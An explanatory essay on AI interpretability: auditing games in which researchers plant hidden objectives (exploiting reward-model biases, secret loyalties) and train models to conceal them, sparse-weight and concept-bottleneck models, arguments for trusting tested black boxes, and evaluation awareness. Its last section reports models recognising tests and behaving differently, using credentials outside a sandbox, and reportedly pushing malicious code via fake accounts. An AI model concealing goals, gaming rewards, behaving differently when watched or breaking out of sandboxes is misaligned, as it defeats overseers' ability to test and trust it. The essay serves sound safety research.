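In 2025 Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. That December the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability, which means choosing a practical problem and testing whether a method helps to solve it.

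The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it wasted time measuring reconstruction error because nobody could say how low the error had to be for a sparse autoencoder to be useful. Practical tests were more informative, but the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

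Google DeepMind now recommends trying the simplest methods first. One is a steering vector, which researchers make by running two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting the model's activity on one from its activity on the other. They then add or subtract the result as the model runs. Anthropic used a vector from a single pair of prompts to make a Claude model less likely to recognise that it was being tested, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

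Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into parts and explaining how the parts interact. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in words and finding the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks by Claude on real systems.

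Some newer tools summarise a model's activity instead of breaking it down fully. One is the Jacobian lens, named after a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved it by grouping similar activity and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates internal activity into sentences. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* (2026), it revealed during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had recognised tests without saying so.

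Neither lab claims that complete understanding is impossible, and Google DeepMind explicitly leaves the possibility open. But finding some problems with a partial method doesn't show that there are no others. That limitation may be acceptable to someone who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake, but it is much more serious for someone who has to certify the model as safe.

### The auditing game of 2025

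In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model, and teams who don't know what the fault is try to find it. This tests interpretability more directly than reconstruction error does, because the researchers know the right answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken.

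The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these. It also began to act on the other five, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, which is roughly what a fully open model gives everyone, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, like a customer of a closed model, and did not find it.

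The game cannot show how much access to the weights alone helped, because every team that had the weights also had the training data. The winners used sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model, and searches of the training data. The data was probably the biggest help, since the invented documents described the biases in plain words. A team that asked for a savoury recipe and got one with chocolate would notice something odd, but could connect it to a general aim much more easily after finding a document about what reward models score highly.

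Marks and colleagues then tried eight techniques, already knowing the model's hidden aim. They could find signs of it with sparse autoencoders. They could also uncover it without tools for inspecting the model's internals, by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This worked because the training had taught the model to keep the aim secret only in its own replies. Many commercial services do not let customers control the format of a conversation in this way, so a customer might not have been able to use this method.

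Anthropic later had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent could question the model and look at its active features. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

### Larger tests in 2026

One game with one planted fault is weak evidence. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit the behaviour, then measured how often an AI agent could find it using different tools.

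Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the models. The most effective ones used another language model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools gave useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. This might be partly because the agent misread their output, so a human expert might do better with them.

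*AuditBench* also suggests that the 2025 game was relatively easy. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, as the model in that game did, were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The change in internal activity often revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text. A fault that a model picked up gradually from trillions of tokens might leave no such trace, so the same tools would probably work less well on an ordinary model than their success in these games suggests.

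In these tests, the training data seems to have helped most when it described the fault, and varied questioning did well without that data. Internal tools have contributed less than their developers hoped, although questioning alone could not have located a cause like Goel and colleagues' refusal feature.

Developers can give auditors this access without publishing anything. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Depending on the task, assessors can see training data, source code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask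 it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

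## Can a language model be built to be interpretable?

Anyone who explains a finished model has to work with whatever structure its training produced. Some developers have therefore changed the training to make the model easier to read. This follows Rudin's advice to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, although a language model cannot be as simple as a rule list or an EBM. OpenAI removed most of the connections in a small model so that people could trace the rest. Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, trained a larger model to pass its predictions through named concepts.

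### Models with few connections

Each neuron in an ordinary language model can have thousands of connections, so tracing one answer means following a huge number of weak influences. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight has no effect on the output, so anyone tracing an answer can ignore it. A neuron with few connections is also less likely to mix unrelated features.

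After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. It gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. The models were trained on Python code, which has strict rules and so provides many small tasks with a clear right answer.

The researchers wrote 20 such tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a search program to look for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

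### How the model closes a quotation mark

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, which are neurons or other single numbers inside the model, and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it records where the quotation starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind.
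2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, finds the position that the first neuron marked. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

A person can check every step of this. For one small task, the circuit provides functional transparency in Creel's sense, because it is the algorithm the model learned, in a form people can read.

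The model still did the task almost perfectly when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit, and it did badly when they removed only the circuit. But the circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so the account is complete for this task but doesn't cover everything those nodes do.

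### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

Another circuit determines how to close a Python list. A simple list such as [1, 2] ends with one bracket, while a list of lists such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with two. To close the list correctly, the model has to track how deeply nested it is.

The circuit doesn't really count the brackets. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail in two situations, which these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the second head treats any average above 0.15 as a nested list:

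| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

The real model made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also went wrong on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

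This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron, because the researchers used the circuit to find inputs that would fool the whole model. The flat-price researchers similarly read two weights and used them to design flats that the model would overvalue.

But the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that such simplifications can hide superposition, although they think the risk is small here. They studied three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

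### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, mainly because of hardware. GPUs are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a block with a few scattered weights takes about as much work as a full one. The researchers expect better software to help but think sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that nobody could feasibly train a leading model this way.

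At any given size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, a single concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other work.

One way around this drawback might be to use a sparse model to help interpret an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. They then changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

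### Tests by other researchers

OpenAI published the sparse models' weights and circuits, so other people could examine them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took single weights and tried to say when each one matters across ordinary text, whereas OpenAI had started with a task.

The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe where those changes occurred, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text and work reliably on ten new samples.

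| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and ordinary models is large and appears in models from two developers. But 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable rule. That share may be too high, because most of the rules concerned only a token and its neighbours, and a weight might respond to something broader. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to test the model on a different collection of Python code because OpenAI had not released the original training data.

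Their study did not repeat the circuit experiments, about which there is some doubt. Freezing the rest of a model at its average values is a fairly lenient test of a circuit. A stricter test replaces those values with ones from unrelated text, and OpenAI's researchers found this much harder for a circuit to pass. J. Drori, who trained the two story models, warned in the title of a 2026 post that such circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful". A circuit can be easy to read and do the task, yet differ from what the full model does when nothing is frozen.

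### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

A design that needs less compute doesn't restrict the weights, but limits how many features can be active at once. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), each layer has to express part of its activity as a short list of features before using that part. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the model itself computes with the features, so they can't be artifacts of a second network.

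Such a layer normally needs a huge table with a direction for every feature, which is slow to load. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each direction from the feature's number. A direction is a list of plus and minus signs, and each sign depends on certain binary digits of that number. The sign is plus if an even number of those digits are ones, and minus if an odd number are. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a position that uses the first and last digits gets a plus, and one that uses only the first digit gets a minus. If the digits for each position are chosen well, any two directions are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere very little.

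The largest of these models has 1.3 billion parameters and costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. Training a model with sparse weights costs far more. The formula gives each feature a direction, but people still have to work out what each feature stands for after training.

### How Steerling-8B uses named concepts

Guide Labs wanted to define its model's concepts before training. The model, Steerling-8B, is a concept bottleneck model like those the dermatologists and blackjack players used, but it has 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of concepts instead of a few.

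No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues made one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage. A program grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, and the language model named the groups. After the team removed incoherent groups and merged duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained. Most are subjects, but some are tones of writing or references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text with these concepts.

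Choosing concepts in advance guarantees that the model has a place for each of them. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder for an image model missed 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists related to its training images, even though it had 65,536 features. But a fixed list leaves out any concept its makers did not think of, so Steerling-8B also learns roughly 100,000 concepts that have no names when training starts.

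Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its internal activity into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, which is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The score of a possible token y is then:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is the concept's direction, a list of numbers that the model learns. W_y is a similar list for the token. Multiplying the matching numbers in Kᵢ and W_y and adding the results shows how much the concept favours the token. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual.

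In this invented example, the model is filling in a missing word in a football report and gives "goal" a score of 5.0:

| Source | Strength | Effect on "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Sports journalism | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Business planning | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts together | | | 1.1 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **5.0** |

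The table looks much like an EBM's. Turning off "football matches" at this point would lower the score by exactly 2.7. A token's chance of being chosen depends on how its score compares with those of the other tokens, and each extra point makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to them.

### What the equation leaves out

Exactness alone shows little, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The parts would add up for any language model and any list of concepts, however irrelevant. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would make the equation exact but practically useless. Their training therefore penalises activity the concepts don't capture, and randomly deletes part of the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

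By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the output in the base model and 89.3% in the version that follows instructions. The residual supplies the rest. Guide Labs considered removing the residual completely but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

There are two ways the measure can overstate how interpretable a model is. It counts unnamed concepts, so the invented example would score 92% even though named concepts supply only 70% of the total. A model could score well and still rely mostly on concepts that someone would have to interpret after training. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If named concepts added 5 points, unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the measure would attribute 91% of the output to concepts, even though they cancelled out and the final score came entirely from the residual.

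The larger omission is where the concept strengths come from. The table shows that "football matches" raised the score of "goal", but not why that concept had a strength of 0.9. An ordinary neural network computes the strengths, and it contains about 96% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They promise answers to particular questions about an output.

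### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that a model must meet before they call it inherently interpretable:

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model itself uses the concepts to produce its output | Concepts feed directly into the scores |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens if someone changes a concept | Each concept's effect on a score is a simple product |
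| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of change | Training included hidden words and, later, artificially strengthened concepts |
| Interpretation | A concept's name accurately describes it | People and a language model checked samples |
| Coverage | Concepts account for enough of the output, and the developer reports the rest | Training discourages use of the residual |

The validity condition explains why Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words and writes in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write from left to right. A user can find out how much a word in the prompt mattered by measuring how the output changes as the word goes from hidden to visible. Because hidden words were part of its training, the model's response to one is more meaningful than an ordinary model's response to a blank that never appeared in training.

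The model can also search its training data for passages that are similar to its answer but worded differently, which OLMoTrace cannot do. But Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused the answer.

The agreement is exact only at the last step, where the model turns concepts into scores. This mattered when Guide Labs tried to steer an early version of the model by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers boosted them, because the model's training had not included such changes. The researchers then added short training phases to teach the model to respond to boosted concepts.

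Steering then worked better. A language model rated the results on scales from 0 to 2, giving 1.25 for how clearly the concept appeared and 1.06 for the quality of the writing. The combined score was 1.15, so steering worked about as well on this test as putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which had scored 1.16 with the early version. Steering made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse.

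### Concept leakage

A concept can contain information that its name doesn't mention, which is called concept leakage. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. The equation would still give the concept's effect on each score correctly, so the first three conditions would hold. But the interpretation condition would fail because the name would be incomplete.

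If an employer used such a model to summarise job applications, an explanation might list "sports" as an influence on a summary's wording when the effect came from the applicant's gender, and a reader would see nothing suspicious. In Smart Check, the number of addresses could similarly have stood in for nationality, but a tester could at least compare that variable with applicants' records. "Sports" in Steerling-8B is a direction the model learned, and its name only describes what the direction is supposed to mean.

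Leakage happens because training rewards the model for predicting text well. If a little information about gender helps with that, the model can store it in any concept that has room. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels early in training, which left less room for extra information. It phased out the replacement later because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

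None of Guide Labs' main measures would reliably detect the problem. One measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but "sports" could contain gender without overlapping with an unnamed concept. The overlap score also worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 in the instruction-following version. Another measure uses a language model to judge whether the words a concept favours most match its name. A "sports" concept that contains gender could still favour "team", "match" and "league" most, and favour "he" only slightly over "she". A direct test would compare the concept's strength on texts that differ only in the gender of the people mentioned.

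### Do people recognise the concepts?

Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and tried to name what the words had in common. The lists covered 100 concepts. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, were borderline in 27% and did not form a concept in 17%.

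In the second part, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them:

| Source of the name | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

So the language model named the concepts at least as well as people did. This is useful evidence that the list is meaningful, but the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. It also tested the list rather than Steerling-8B, which might use a well-named concept in a way that does not fit the name. To test the model itself, Guide Labs relied on the language-model judge, which rated the match between concepts and their favoured words 3.77 out of 5 on average.

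### The cost in accuracy

Guide Labs tested whether interpretability makes a language model worse by training small models with and without the concept module, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. It tested both models that write from left to right and models that fill in hidden words. The module's disadvantage did not grow with scale. In the left-to-right models, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the lowest error achieved by about 13% without the module and 15% with it.

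Part of the reason is that the list of concepts stayed the same size. The module makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it burdens the smallest models most. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. But they hope to use millions of concepts eventually, and a longer list would take up more of the model.

Guide Labs' measures of interpretability also improved with scale in the small models. Steerling-8B roughly followed the trend, although concepts accounted for somewhat less of its output than the forecast 91.5%. These results don't establish that larger models become easier to understand overall, because they concern the concept module and don't measure whether the network that computes the strengths became easier to follow.

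Guide Labs then compared Steerling-8B with other open models of about its size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The figures are average scores on standard tests, with a different set of tests in each column:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
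| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the base version comes within about 10% of the others' average, a good result for the computing power it used. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what most people would use, scores about 26% below its rivals and about a third below OLMo 2, a fully open model whose workings people cannot interpret.

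Part of the gap probably comes from training rather than from the concepts. Steerling-8B had less training, and its first training data contained little maths or code. Guide Labs also hid too many words late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge until a further round of training restored it. The fairest comparison would be with an identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, but Guide Labs made that comparison only at smaller sizes.

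Guide Labs made all of these measurements itself. The company has released the model, so other researchers can test the concepts for leakage or check how much of the output depends on the named concepts. Those two tests would be more informative than another comparison of benchmark scores.

### Distance from the leading models

Neither design is nearly as capable as the models most people use. OpenAI's researchers hope eventually to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which the company announced in 2020. Training Steerling-8B took about a quarter of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The models compared with it in the table date from 2023 to early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of them.

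Sparse weights let people follow a calculation from beginning to end, but they are too expensive for a leading model. A large company could afford to add a concept module to its next model if the scaling results hold. Users could then see which concepts favoured each word, but the concepts would not explain the part of the model that contains more than 99% of its parameters.

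## Is testing enough if nobody understands the model?

Nobody can fully explain a leading language model, and even Steerling-8B's network is mostly unexplained. Some philosophers argue that people can still have good reason to trust such models, because tests can show that a model works even if nobody knows how.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared medical AI with medicines. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have also prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

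Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many experts expected to protect them. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

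London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In much of medicine, knowledge of causes is incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works.
2. A careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody can explain why.
3. Patients suffer if doctors give up accuracy for an explanation that does not make decisions more reliable.
4. So in these areas, doctors should choose AI models by their tested performance, and regulators should not require every model to be interpretable.

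The tests would have to be demanding. London wants regulators to approve a model only for specified tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it in varied settings, compare it with current practice in trials on new patients, and keep checking it as medical practice changes.

London also reads the pneumonia case differently from the researchers who worked on it. The model was right that asthma patients who got the usual care died less often. The mistake would have been to use it to predict how those patients would do without that care, which nobody had tested. That is fair, but the researchers noticed the problem by reading a model, before it affected any patients. A trial might have revealed it only after people with asthma had been sent home because of the model.

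The argument is weaker wherever Rudin is right that an interpretable model would be just as accurate, because patients would then lose nothing by having one. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, which can change within months, while a tablet is the same in every hospital and human bodies change slowly. Developers also update their models, so a trial of one version is only indirect evidence about the next. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses this problem alongside changes in the data.

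### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a more general theory. They developed it for computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

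Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies this to computers:

1. People are justified in believing the results of a process that is usually right.
2. Evidence from outside a computation can show that it is usually right, even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. So people can be justified in believing a computation's results without following how it reached them.

The evidence can come from several sources. The last column of this table applies each one to neural networks, which are not what the 2018 paper was about:

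| Source of evidence | For a simulation | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly | Possible for the training code, but nobody wrote the rules the network learned |
| Validation | Comparing results with measurements | Comparing outputs with the right answers for new cases |
| Robustness | Seeing whether different models agree | Possible, but models trained on the same data can share a fault |
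| Track record | Looking at past successes and failures | Useful while the model and its inputs stay much the same |
| Expert knowledge | Asking whether the results make sense | Harder if the model knows more than the experts |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert opinion, partly because these methods rest on mathematics. Much of that advantage disappears with a neural network, because there are no intended equations to compare its learned rules with. Agreement between models may not help much either. In the pneumonia project, the readable rules and the logistic regression both treated asthma as protective because they had learned from the same kind of hospital records.

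The theory also requires reasons to trust the checks themselves. For example, a simulation that relies on a faulty random-number generator is unreliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. But explanations face a similar problem, since somebody has to check that they are faithful.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss the basis of trust in medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, and Durán extends the theory, computational reliabilism, to algorithms generally in *Beyond transparency* (2025). *Beyond transparency* calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, but whether it does depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a model is right for 95% of all patients and a doctor for 92%, but for patients over 80 the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor 90%. An 85-year-old should probably believe the doctor,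 unless the model does better in some narrower group the patient belongs to. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* concludes for this kind of reason that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle whom to believe when a doctor and a model disagree.

Reliabilists still have a reason to want open development. Recent versions of reliabilism count public debate, stress tests and other outside scrutiny as evidence of reliability, according to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Outsiders can scrutinize a model more when its developer publishes it, even if it remains a black box.

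### Justification without explanation

A model can be reliable and still do something unfair. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) therefore ask for a moral justification as well as reliability. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man donates blood to find out whether he has a disease, because that is easier than going to his doctor for a test. Convenience explains his donation but does not justify it, since seeing the doctor would not have put anyone else at risk.

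They compare reviewing an AI decision with hearing an appeal. An appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what really went on in the trial judge's mind. Their argument is:

1. People affected by a decision are entitled to good reasons for it, which may differ from its causes.
2. Others can judge whether there are good reasons by examining the decision process and its effects, without knowing how the model computed its output.
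3. So if a model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, people can trust it even if nobody can explain it.

One of their cases is a kidney queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 younger Black patients in good health. A Black patient in 57th place could object to that pattern without seeing the model's weights, and listing the weights would not make it fair. The UK's liver score also supports their view, because its equations were public but the five-year limit still needed a moral defence.

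The argument about good reasons is persuasive, but the causes of a decision can matter too. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They also say that society may want to keep race out of organ allocation whatever the consequences. Enforcing that rule requires finding out whether the model uses race. If race is an input, a tester can change it and see whether the output changes. Testing for a combination of other variables that stands in for race is much harder.

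Another of their examples partly undermines their argument. They imagine a transparent, otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They conclude that understanding does not guarantee trust, because people who read the algorithm would stop trusting it. But those people would be right to stop trusting it, and they would know to do so only because they could read it. With a black box, the rule might go unnoticed for years, because few testers would think to check whether a patient's car affected the result.

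### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

All three arguments depend on tests, and it is possible to calculate how much a clean set of tests proves. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
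| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

A model that fails more than once in 1,000 cases would pass 3,000 tests in a row less than 5% of the time. If a model does pass them all, statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

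Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the use. A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. The tests also have to be independent. Thirty questions, each reworded 100 times, may provide little more evidence than 30 tests.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 X-rays, of which 30 come from portable machines, and finds no errors. For the portable machines alone, 30 clean tests give an upper bound of nearly 10% on the error rate. If another hospital takes a fifth of its X-rays on portable machines, the same model could be wrong about one in 50 patients there, which is about 20 times the original bound.

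This is distribution shift, and both theories of testing allow for it. London asks for tests in varied settings, and Durán and Formanek say only that a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a similar situation. But it is hard to know which differences between situations matter. Amsterdam's pilot was a field test on real applicants, and the model did worse in it than on the city's earlier test data.

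Understanding a model can help testers choose test cases. OpenAI's researchers examined a circuit in their sparse model and predicted that a stray bracket in a comment would make the model close a list wrongly. A random sample of Python code might contain very few such comments.

### Language models that suspect a test

A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which a medicine in a clinical trial cannot do. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

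The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model passed 3,000 such tests, but in 96% of them it considered that it might be in a test. Only the other 120 would show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and passing 120 tests puts an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, or one failure in 40. This calculation is pessimistic, because considering that it might be in a test may not change what a model does. But the 120 tests might be unusual in other ways, so even that bound may not hold in real use.

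In its own audits, Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test appeared to influence a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 32% of the Claude Opus 5 transcripts scored 6 or higher.

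Anthropic asks its models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. If they did, suspecting a test would not affect their behaviour. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could estimate this by running the same tests with the suspicion suppressed, as it has done for an earlier model using steering vectors.

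An improvement is hard to interpret without such an estimate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have disagreed over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of their training or because they knew about the test.

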